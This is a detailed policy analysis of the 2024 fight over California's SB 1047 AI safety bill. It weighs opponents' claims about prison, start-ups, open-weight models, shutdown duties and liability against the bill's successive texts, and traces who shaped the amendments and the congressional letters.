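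Midha had already applied the capture argument to SB 1047, which he called "blatant regulatory capture". He expected large companies to use their lawyers and lobbyists to shape its definitions while small ones struggled to comply. Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms, and a rule can help a large company that dislikes it. But the largest companies were not asking for this rule, and their opposition makes it unlikely that they had captured the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) described Meta, Microsoft and Google as vocal opponents and reported that all three had sent lawmakers long letters about it. Chamber of Progress, whose members included Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, told the committee that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

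### Prison for failing to foresee misuse

The Y Combinator letter claimed that, because of the bill's perjury clause, developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, 2024).

The bill required a certificate under penalty of perjury both before and after the June amendments. But in California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something material that one knows to be false, so an executive who honestly reported that a model seemed safe would not have committed perjury if a criminal later found a way to misuse it. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the claim "categorically false" and noted that people also sign tax returns under penalty of perjury. The text printed in early June also protected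 developers who made honest mistakes when certifying, before training, that a model would lack dangerous capabilities. It treated a good-faith error as compliance if the developer reported it promptly and stopped using the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

Wiener overstated his case when he told Politico that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison", because an executive who knowingly lied in the certificate could have been imprisoned. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* defended the prison claim on this basis, noting that perjury carries a sentence of up to four years in California. It also gave the example of a developer being investigated for perjury after a criminal used its model to write an innocent-looking email for a phishing attack. That example is mistaken because perjury would require the developer to have lied to the state,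 regardless of what the criminal did with the email.

In a reply to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer accepted that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued more narrowly that executives would have to swear to predictions about the size and likelihood of catastrophes, on which experts disagree (a16z, 2024). The letter said that executives would list every conceivable risk for fear of being prosecuted over an omission, which would make the certificates useless. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an essay published by the online-teaching company DeepLearning.AI, likewise asked how developers could swear that their protections were "appropriate" when leading researchers could not agree on what that meant.

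This is a reasonable objection to the certificate, since people act on a fear of prosecution even when a conviction is unlikely, and lawyers pad disclosures. It supports a clearer standard or an unsworn statement, which is what legislators eventually adopted, but it doesn't justify the sentence more than 140 founders had signed. The venture-capital association NVCA (2024) put the point accurately at the time, warning of possible imprisonment for "misrepresenting a model's capabilities", and Andreessen Horowitz used nearly the same words in its introduction to the Midha interview.

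The firm's lawyer also used the vocabulary of free speech in the August letter, which ran fourteen pages and was addressed to the bill's author, but did not argue that SB 1047 violated the First Amendment. The lawyer twice predicted a "chilling effect" and compared shutdown mechanisms to backdoors in encryption. A footnote cited *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online. The letter's constitutional objections were that the bill interfered with interstate commerce, reached outside the state's territory and was too vague.

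### Proof that a model can do no harm

Midha said developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the dangers the bill listed, and asked how anyone could prove a negative. In a June letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics, *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), academics and advocacy groups similarly said developers would have to guarantee before training that nobody could use their models for various harmful purposes.

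The bill called for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Lovely noted that this definition was already in the bill when Midha spoke. The bill also banned release only if there was an "unreasonable risk" of a critical harm, so a developer could release a model with some remaining risk. The June amendments later excluded harms from information that was already public.

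In his letter, Wiener described the duty as a safety evaluation and some basic precautions, which large laboratories had already promised the White House. He added that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected these duties and a catastrophe followed. This understated the state's power to intervene early, because the June text also allowed a court to act on an imminent threat to public safety.

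The claim about proof reflected a real problem. Before the June amendments, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by giving reasonable assurance, before training, that a model would not come close to having a hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer has to train a model before testing it. The exemption was optional, and a developer who couldn't claim it could still train the model with safeguards. But the committee agreed that the arrangement was confusing and removed it the same week Midha's interview appeared.

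By August, Andreessen Horowitz had reversed its complaint, from arguing that the standard was impossible to meet to arguing that it was too vague. In its letter, the firm quoted the definition of reasonable assurance and objected that the bill gave no guidance on what the phrase meant, short of certainty. Vagueness is a legitimate concern, especially with large penalties attached, but to raise it the firm had to acknowledge that the bill did not demand certainty.

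### The burden on start-ups

Midha predicted that most start-ups would have to leave for friendlier states or countries, and called the bill a "regressive tax on AI innovation". Wiener replied that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, "i.e., only large labs, not startups". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also told businesses that the $100 million training cost was the key figure to watch.

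SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. A start-up that spent $5 million on computing to train its own model would have exceeded neither. If it rented AI chips for $2 an hour, it could buy 2.5 million chip-hours. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 percent of full speed would complete about 1.4 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so the training run would use roughly 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That is about one twenty-eighth of the compute threshold, and $5 million is one-twentieth of the cost threshold.

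Under SB 1047, this start-up would not have had to write a safety protocol, hire an auditor, sign a certificate, report incidents or meet any of the bill's other requirements. The company renting it chips would not have had to ask about its plans either, because that duty applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. If the start-up had instead spent its $5 million fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, it would still have used far fewer than the 3 × 10^25 operations at which it became responsible for the result. Anyone harmed by its product could still have sued it under ordinary negligence law.

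Many founders who signed the Y Combinator letter were probably in a similar position. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* described signatories in fields such as healthcare and finance, where companies usually build products on models that others have trained. The bill could still have affected them indirectly if their suppliers raised prices, withdrew a model under a court order or stopped publishing weights.

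Andreessen Horowitz argued in its August letter that the bill would reach start-ups directly because early-stage companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors. But companies also spend their funding on salaries, experiments and other models, while the bill counted only the computing cost of training one model. Some start-ups able to spend $100 million on a single model would have crossed the threshold. These fit the founders' definition of Little Tech as anything that is not an incumbent, but they are far from the garage start-ups that the founders' agenda describes as the origin of great companies.

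The letter also said that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The bill did count modified copies as covered model derivatives, but it placed its safety duties on the developer, defined as whoever had trained the original model or fine-tuned it past the compute threshold. A start-up that adapted a model without passing that threshold was not a developer. The letter then listed three existing models, including Meta's largest Llama, as already above the fine-tuning threshold. But that threshold applied to fine-tuning covered models, and none existed yet.

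Both sides were partly right about the threat to leave California. Wiener said moving would not help, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the text did not include this provision, and the June definition of a developer indeed did not mention California. The omission was worth correcting, but it mattered little to a start-up whose models were too small to be covered by the bill.

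### Whether cheaper computing would bring in smaller firms

Midha argued that the threshold would "quickly expand" to cover small developers as computing became cheaper and training more efficient. The firm's August letter compared the bill to 1990s export controls on computers above a certain speed, a limit that today's smartphones would exceed.

Midha's interviewer took the comparison too far, claiming that an Apple Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat under "this bill's parameters". The old export controls measured a computer's speed, while SB 1047 counted all the operations used to train a model. A G4 could perform about a billion operations per second, so it would have needed around three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

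Under the two-part test, cheaper computing would also have taken models out of the bill. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $139 million on the assumptions used above. If the price fell to $1.40, the same run would cost $97 million and the bill would no longer apply to it. The committee worried that if dangerous models became cheap to train, the legislature would have to lower the $100 million figure. Midha said the figure was flawed because nobody knew whether it included salaries or data, but the bill specified that only computing power counted, at the average market price when training began.

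The argument does hold for the fine-tuning rule, which had no minimum cost in June. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour, too much for most start-ups. At an eighth of that price, it would have cost about $5 million, and a fairly small company could have become responsible for a covered model. Andreessen Horowitz was right to point out this gap. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), closed it with a $10 million minimum.

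### Critics with narrower objections

Some opponents made their case without the prison claim. Lovely, whose article accused Andreessen Horowitz of lying, named Timothy Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, and Dean Ball as critics who had argued in good faith. Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University, objected to regulating the models themselves. He thought the law should govern what people do with AI, and that an agency created to supervise frontier models would tend to expand its powers over time.

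Ball's worry about the agency has a basis in the bill. The Frontier Model Division would have collected fees from the companies it oversaw and could have revised the compute thresholds every year. The $100 million minimum would have limited how far it could widen the bill's coverage on its own, but a later legislature could have lowered that figure, perhaps on the agency's advice.

Andreessen Horowitz's main proposal was also the broader position that government should regulate the use of AI and not its development. In its August letter, the firm pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Punishing the person responsible is often enough for fraud or fake images. Punishment is a weaker answer to the harms listed in SB 1047, because a prosecution comes after the deaths, and someone prepared to cause mass casualties may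 not be afraid of prison. A developer's tests before release might reveal the danger in time to act.

Midha went further and asked for "zero liability at the model layer". Wiener had pointed out that people harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary tort law, whatever the model had cost to train. The firm replied that contracts with users often limit such claims, at least where the loss is purely financial. Defeating SB 1047 would still have left the existing liability in place, and removing it, as Midha proposed, would have required a new law.

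## Whether SB 1047 would have stopped the open release of AI models

Y Combinator's letter claimed that SB 1047's "kill switch" and safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". The coalition letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier. Wiener replied that the claim of a ban was false and that he strongly supported open-source development.

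SB 1047 would have allowed developers to publish model weights, except for covered models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which it barred developers from releasing in either open or closed form. But an open-weight developer gives up control of a model at release, so it may be unable to meet a duty that a closed developer can meet easily. The dispute concerned future models, since Meta had trained its largest Llama, released in July 2024, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold.

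### Shutting down copies in other people's hands

Developers cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers, so requiring them to do so would have amounted to a ban on open release. The spring version of SB 1047 came close to such a ban. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and its copies on all machines "within the custody, control, or possession of a person", without specifying which person. The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) narrowed this to machines held by the original developer or by the operator of a large computing cluster. It also exempted models that people had obtained under a standard public licence, but the California Chamber of Commerce called the wording unnecessarily difficult to interpret.

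The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the definition later that month. Developers now had to be able to stop the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". In its August letter, a16z argued that the words about control applied only to derivatives, and concluded that the duty still covered models that had left the developer's hands. The same text weakened this reading by counting an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, which made a copy that somebody had downloaded a derivative outside the developer's control. Legislators still changed the wording, and the final text limits the duty to covered models and derivatives that the developer controls.

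The committee also explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model, and that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". This largely answers a16z's comparison with encryption backdoors, since developers would not have had to put anything in the weights.

The bill's shutdown requirement was easier on open models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, noted in his *Guide to SB 1047* that open-weight developers did not have to shut down copies they had given away. He thought this could be a serious problem if someone ever needed to stop a released model.

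### Who answers for a modified model

The rules on derivatives were a bigger obstacle to open release. A covered model derivative was a copy of a covered model with limited changes or none, and the original developer had to consider the risks of derivatives as well as the model itself. The committee's reason was that the earlier text exempted derivatives from most duties, so a company could have copied its own model to different machines and claimed that the copy was exempt.

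A copy of a model can be trained so much further that it is really somebody else's model, but early versions of the bill still treated it as a derivative of the original. After meeting open-source developers, Wiener wrote on 20 May that he was considering a change. The 5 June text moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25 percent of the computing power used to train it. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called this "The Big Fix". The committee soon replaced the percentage with a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, this lowered the threshold from 2.5 × 10^26 operations to 3 × 10^25.

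The $10 million threshold was added to the bill in August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, described it as a permanent protection for open source (*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). According to FastDemocracy's legislative history, a committee approved the bill with amendments on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 and 22 August.

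Calvin correctly said that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no obligations as a developer. Under the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a fine-tuner became the responsible developer only if they both spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar figure, which would only rise with inflation.

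### A model altered for $1 million and for $20 million

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model and then publishes the weights. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed earlier, the training run uses 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so the bill covers the model. Another company downloads the model and spends $1 million on fine-tuning, which buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^23 operations. A third company spends $20 million on fine-tuning, which buys 10 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^25 operations.

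The third company spent twice the dollar threshold but did less than half the computing needed to become responsible for the result. Reaching that amount of computing would have cost about $42 million at that price. If computing later fell to 90 cents per chip-hour, $20 million would buy 3.2 × 10^25 operations, and the company would become a developer under either text. The original model would still be covered, because the bill calculated its training cost using prices when training began.

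| Fine-tuning of the released model | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million at $2 per chip-hour | Original developer responsible; fine-tuner owes nothing under the bill | Fine-tuner owes nothing under the bill; original developer probably responsible, but the wording is defective |
| $20 million at $2 per chip-hour | Original developer responsible; fine-tuner owes nothing under the bill | Same, but the original developer owes only reasonable care |
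| $20 million at $0.90 per chip-hour | Fine-tuner becomes the developer of a new covered model | Same |

The original developer was mainly responsible for work before release. Its safety protocol, tests and safeguards had to cover derivatives as well as the original model. The final text replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care and dropped the perjury clause. Under both versions, the original developer did not have to supervise the company that spent $1 million, be able to shut down that company's copy, or report safety incidents that affected only that copy.

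A fine-tuner that became a developer would have had all of a developer's duties for its own model, including, under the final text, yearly audits from 2026.

The final text's list of derivatives has a defect. It includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million is neither a covered model nor a derivative, so nobody has duties specific to it. The drafters probably did not intend this. The bill's supporters understood the original developer to remain responsible, as Mowshowitz wrote, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

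Even on the literal reading, the original developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning. Its testing procedure had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The bill also would have barred the developer from releasing the original model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "materially enable" a critical harm. A court could therefore have held the developer responsible for publishing a model that was easy to make dangerous, without deciding whether the altered copy was a derivative.

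### Howard's argument from changeable weights

Jeremy Howard's *Politicians can't change math* (2024) makes the best-known technical argument that open-weight developers could not comply with SB 1047. Releasing a model means handing over a large mathematical function whose numbers the recipient can change. Developers cannot prevent those changes, and they cannot build a model that behaves the same after them. In practice, Howard wrote, altering less than 0.1 percent of the numbers can completely change the model's behaviour. He argued that nobody can therefore give an assurance that a released model will never be used for harm. If the law demands one, developers will stop releasing models, and everyone else will have to rely on services run by companies such as OpenAI.

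Howard compared the bill to making a microwave manufacturer promise, under penalty of perjury, that its ovens would be harmless even after someone had modified up to 25 percent of them. A sensible manufacturer would then stop selling ovens and offer to heat people's food instead.

The technical part of this argument is sound, and the committee's analysis supports it. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The committee compared this with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The training data was 65 million times larger. Yet the bill left the original developer responsible for a modified model until somebody had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the minimum computing power for a covered model. The committee wrote that it was "not clear" that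 a developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of modifications.

Howard was less accurate about the bill. He wrote that the 25 percent rule applied to the share of weights changed, but it applied to the computing power used for fine-tuning. This mistake does not help the bill's defenders, because a small amount of computing can change every weight in a model. He also relied on an old version of the bill. By 28 June, the date of his essay, the committee's amendments had removed both the 25 percent rule and the passage on hazardous capabilities that he quoted. His quotation, "has does not have a hazardous capability", includes a word that the legislature had crossed out.

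The more important problem with Howard's argument is that he showed only that a developer can't be certain about a released model, while SB 1047 required reasonable assurance and allowed release with some remaining risk. The August change to reasonable care moved the standard further from a guarantee. A developer could have met that standard and still been wrong about the model.

Whether an open-weight developer could meet the bill's standard would depend on why the model seemed safe. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that training cheaply. A model may also be safe because it lacks the knowledge or skill to help much with a biological weapon, and a small amount of fine-tuning is much less likely to add that. Testers can check this before release by removing the refusals, fine-tuning the model on relevant material and measuring how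 much help it gives. The 5 June text called for something similar, including fine-tuning by outside experts trying to bring out dangerous abilities. If the model still gave little help in such tests, its developer would have had good grounds for releasing it.

Howard's argument is much stronger for a model that has a dangerous ability and is safe only because it refuses to use it. A closed developer could add filters, watch for suspicious requests and ban customers who made them, but an open-weight developer could not rely on any of these safeguards once the weights were public. The same rule could therefore have allowed the closed release and prohibited the open one. Mowshowitz was right that the bill applied the same rules to both, but those rules would have restricted open models more than closed ones as models became more capable.

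This partly supports the coalition's prediction of a gradual phase-out. If frontier models in general became able to help cause mass casualties, SB 1047 would probably have ended their open release. Its supporters would regard that as the purpose of the bill. The bill would have affected models of a given size only temporarily, because falling computing prices would eventually have put new models of that size outside its scope.

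Howard proposed two alternatives. One was to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. The other was to hold developers responsible for how people use their models, but only while the models remain unchanged. The second proposal would make compliance possible for open developers, but it would also let a company publish a model whose only safeguard against a dangerous ability was refusing requests, and avoid liability once a user removed that safeguard. Howard himself observed that models are easy to modify, which is the main reason to doubt that such a rule would prevent much harm. The rule would also be more lenient than American product law, under which courts sometimes hold manufacturers liable for alterations they should have foreseen.

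### The liability that remained

After the August amendments, a company such as Meta still faced real legal risk if it released a covered model. The state attorney general could sue if the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a $150 million model, civil penalties could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one, which is little for Meta, whose 2023 revenue was about $135 billion. Damages would matter far more, because the bill's threshold for harm was mass casualties or $500 million in losses, and a court could add punitive damages.

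Meta could not have used Llama's licence to escape this liability. Open-source licences normally disclaim responsibility for what users do with the software, but the bill's final text voided any contract term that waived liability for violating it or shifted that liability to users in return for access.

The amendments narrowed the harms for which a developer could be held responsible. The final text covered only harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This would have protected developers of frontier models less than developers of small ones, since few criminals can spend $100 million on training. The exclusion for information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere would probably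 have helped more.

This was a bigger change for open-weight developers than supporters suggested when they argued that it added little to existing negligence law. In an ordinary negligence case, Meta could argue that a criminal who retrained its model was responsible for the resulting harm, and courts have not settled how far a developer must guard against such retraining. SB 1047 would have required developers by statute to consider it. The bill would also have given the attorney general a record of protocols, test results and audits to use. A court would have compared Meta's precautions with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, including some that never released weights.

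There is little evidence on whether SB 1047 would have stopped Meta from releasing its models openly. In an August letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Rep. Zoe Lofgren warned that companies might not release models in California, and pointed to Meta's decision to withhold a multimodal model (one that handles images as well as text) from Europe. The comparison is loose, because Meta's reported difficulty in Europe was with data-protection rules on training material, not liability for misuse, and it still released its largest text model there that July. Meta later became more selective about open release although SB 1047 never took effect, which suggests that its business strategy mattered at least as much as such a law would have.

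### Who spoke for open release

Meta had the most direct interest because it was the American company most likely to publish a covered model. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told Wiener that the bill demanded compliance with "standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta also argued, as Local News Matters reported, that developers would release less for fear of being held responsible for every use of their code. Meta knew its own plans best, but because it opposed the bill, it also had an incentive to exaggerate how much less it would release.

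The AI Alliance asked Newsom to veto the bill on similar grounds, saying it would limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make them more reliant on proprietary ones. IBM and Meta, which both publish open models, launched the alliance. Its founding members and collaborators also include universities, CERN and the Linux Foundation, which have their own reasons to want open models, so the statement reflects more than Meta's interests.

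Andreessen Horowitz disclosed in its August letter that it had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, including open-source developers. The firm claimed that the bill contained "no specific benefits or protections for open-source models" and that guidelines from the bill's open-source advisory committee could only add to their burdens. It overlooked the shutdown exemption for derivatives outside a developer's control. The June text also directed the guidelines at open-source models that could not cause critical harms, which are the models least likely to need restrictions.

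More independent critics tended to stay closer to the bill's text. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported effective regulation and liked his plan for a public computing cluster. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and has campaigned for open software for decades. EleutherAI is a non-profit group that trains and publishes models. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, so it has a commercial interest in their supply, and it was a founding member of the AI Alliance.

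The three organisations asked the legislature to define reasonable assurance more precisely and to reconsider the duty to identify tests for derivatives. They pointed out that the developer of a word processor cannot assure anyone that no criminal will use it to write a ransom note. A ransom note is far below the bill's threshold for critical harm, but the example shows how hard it is to control a general-purpose tool after release. They also wanted the bill to define open-source AI more broadly, because it required a model to be freely modifiable and so left out models released with restrictions. That change would have had little effect on safety duties, which did not depend on whether a model counted as open source.

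A week or two later, legislators replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard and required developers to record specific tests before release rather than before training. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) still warned of "serious harm" to the open-source ecosystem as the bill went to Newsom. The bill still made developers responsible for derivatives of their models, though in a milder form.

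In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, called the bill an attack on open source. He objected that developers would have to protect "all covered model derivatives" against misuse and unsafe modification. His quotation left out the next four words, "controlled by the developer", which exempted copies controlled by other people from that duty. Ng had a stronger case when he warned that the proposed state agency could lower the fine-tuning threshold far enough to cover small teams. The June text allowed this, but the $10 million minimum later prevented it. Ng ran AI Fund, which invests in AI start-ups, and sat on Amazon's board. Howard had a smaller commercial interest as a co-founder of Answer.AI, a venture-funded research company that works with open models.

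Academics made a different case. Few of them could afford to train a covered model, and the bill would have placed no obligations on most of them, but they depended on companies to publish models they could study. Joseph Gonzalez, a professor at Berkeley, wrote in a message accompanying an *Open Letter* to Newsom that the bill would kill open-source development that research needs, including AI safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models". Their concern about access was legitimate, but it depended on a prediction about how Meta and other large developers would respond.

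The letter listed 228 signatories, some of whom had both academic and commercial roles. Two of the first three names were Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, Berkeley professors who had co-founded Databricks. The company was backed by Andreessen Horowitz and had published its own open-weight model in March 2024. LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, without mentioning his job at Meta. Three people from Andreessen Horowitz's businesses and three other Meta employees signed too. The letter's sentence about a "downstream chilling effect" matches the one that Goldman attributed to Andreessen Horowitz.

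Stoica told CalMatters that if SB 1047 passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but Chinese developers still took the lead in open-weight models during 2025. This is only a partial test of his prediction, because the bill never became law.

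## What the SB 1047 campaign changed among legislators and in the press

SB 1047 met almost no recorded opposition in its first months. Three Senate committees approved it in April and May 2024 with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* and *Votes*. FastDemocracy is the source for the late August floor votes.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
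| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, accepting the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

The privacy committee voted the day before Andreessen Horowitz published its interview with Midha, so the bill had cleared five of these eight votes before most of the public campaign began. Legislators amended the bill repeatedly, including on 30 April, 5 June, 20 June, 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. Those who got the changes they wanted were often not the bill's loudest opponents.

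### Who asked for the amendments

Open-source developers won the earliest important changes to the bill. Wiener met some of them in the spring, and the AI Alliance made its objections public in May. The 5 June amendments then narrowed the shutdown requirement and shifted responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily. Y Combinator circulated its letter more than two weeks later, so its campaign can't have caused these amendments.

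The changes later in June were partly a response to objections from established businesses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption that the California Chamber of Commerce had called a catch-22. The committee's staff also had their own concerns, such as the loophole for copied models.

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, prompted much of the August rewrite. In a July letter, it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and stopped the attorney general from suing before any harm had occurred. A *San Francisco Chronicle* story, republished by Government Technology as *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, credited Anthropic with the removal of the new agency, whose work would pass to an existing state body. Legislators accepted only part of the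 company's request on lawsuits, and the attorney general could still sue over an imminent threat to public safety.

Several groups could claim credit for replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Andreessen Horowitz had called the old standard vague, and Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had asked for a more precise definition a week before the amendments. Anthropic had used the new term when it proposed that, after a catastrophe, the quality of a developer's safety plan should help decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

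The venture capitalists are the most likely source of the other two August changes. The *Chronicle* traced the $10 million minimum for fine-tuners to "concerns coming from Tan's corner", referring to Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator. a16z had also pointed out the missing minimum in its letter of 2 August. The newspaper did not say who had asked Wiener to drop the perjury clause, but it reported that Tan and others had cited the clause when they said developers could go to jail. Wiener probably dropped it because of that claim.

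Anthropic's proposals changed the bill more than the venture capitalists' did. The perjury clause applied only to executives who lied to the state, and few start-ups could have afforded enough fine-tuning to become responsible for a covered model. Anthropic's proposals removed a regulator that could have revised the thresholds every year, along with most of the state's power to penalize a careless developer before anyone was hurt. On 21 August, Amodei told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, while Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator continued to oppose it. Still, Wiener may have found a moderate critic's requests easier to grant because other critics were trying to defeat the bill.

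### The letters from Congress

California Democrats in the US House of Representatives issued five statements against SB 1047 in less than two weeks. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, published a statement on 13 August. On 15 August, the day a key Assembly committee approved the bill, both joined six colleagues in a letter asking Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, publicly opposed it on 16 August, and Lofgren and Anna Eshoo wrote to the Speaker of the California Assembly on 19 August.

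At least four of the five documents mention small companies. Khanna said the bill would be "punishing of individual entrepreneurs and small businesses", in the statement reprinted in Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Pelosi ended her statement by calling for small entrepreneurs and academia, rather than big tech, to dominate AI. Three of the documents (Lofgren's letter, the joint letter, and the letter from Lofgren and Eshoo) argue that the bill would harm open-source development and warn that AI work would leave California.

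Lofgren's letter, Khanna's and Pelosi's statements, and the letter to the Assembly Speaker do not mention free speech. Nobody on either side seems to have quoted anything about it from the joint letter. The closest thing to a civil-liberties argument was a passage on users, "including their privacy rights", which NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) took from the House members. NetChoice is a trade association that often sues states over internet laws on First Amendment grounds, so it had good reason to use a free-speech passage if there was one.

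The members' most persistent objection was that the bill dealt with speculative dangers and ignored real ones. Lofgren listed misinformation, discrimination and sexual deepfakes among the harms it neglected. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that California usually considers such proposals one at a time, while Congress often combines them. He named nine other AI bills then before the legislature, several on the subjects Lofgren had raised, and said that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting those.

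Two of Lofgren's factual claims closely match earlier claims by the bill's opponents. In the letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that developers would have to add kill switches to turn off an AI system at any time, and that no entrepreneur would build on a system whose developer "could pull the plug". Y Combinator had also warned of a "kill switch". As Wiener pointed out, the duty did not extend to models outside the developer's possession, so a start-up that had downloaded open weights would have kept its copy. A start-up that rented access to a closed model already depended on a supplier that could cut it off.

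Lofgren also wrote that the bill required firms to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Meta's Rob Sherman made a similar complaint to Wiener about missing standards. NIST had published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models in July, so Lofgren was right only that no final version existed. Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House members from Encode Justice, a youth organization that co-sponsored SB 1047, says the bill did not require developers to follow the guidance.

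Two days after Lofgren wrote, the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) repeated her sentence but shortened it carelessly, so that "does not yet exist" described NIST itself, which was founded in 1901.

The members had less basis than they implied for predicting that companies would leave. Wiener repeated that firms could not escape the bill by moving, and added that people had made the same prediction about the state's data-privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy, saying that reasonable regulation with a small compliance burden would not drive away the region's technology industry.

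Writing after the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised a new requirement for public reporting and supported the protections for whistleblowers. They still thought the bill would push developers towards closed models, and argued that the government should instead control the physical tools for making biological and other weapons. They also wrote that a rule in California would not stop somebody in another state from publishing a modified model that Californians could then download. This is a fair point about any state law on open weights, though a developer doing business in California would have had to obey the bill wherever its engineers worked.

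Lofgren and Eshoo's argument about small companies is harder to follow. Supporters said that only a few large firms would have to comply. The two members answered that those firms might then influence the regulatory process to protect their power, and they asked for "pathways for small firms to safely comply with the same requirements", although small firms had nothing to comply with. They used the exemption for start-ups as evidence that the bill would hurt start-ups, making the same charge of regulatory capture that Midha had made in June.

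Shared mistakes suggest a common source but don't show what it was. Gandhi accused the House members of echoing industry talking points, and the *Chronicle* also noticed that their arguments resembled those of Meta and of venture capitalists who claimed to speak for "little tech". Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their staff were in constant contact with academics, civil society, companies of all sizes, open-source developers and venture capital. They would have heard the campaign's arguments from several of these groups.

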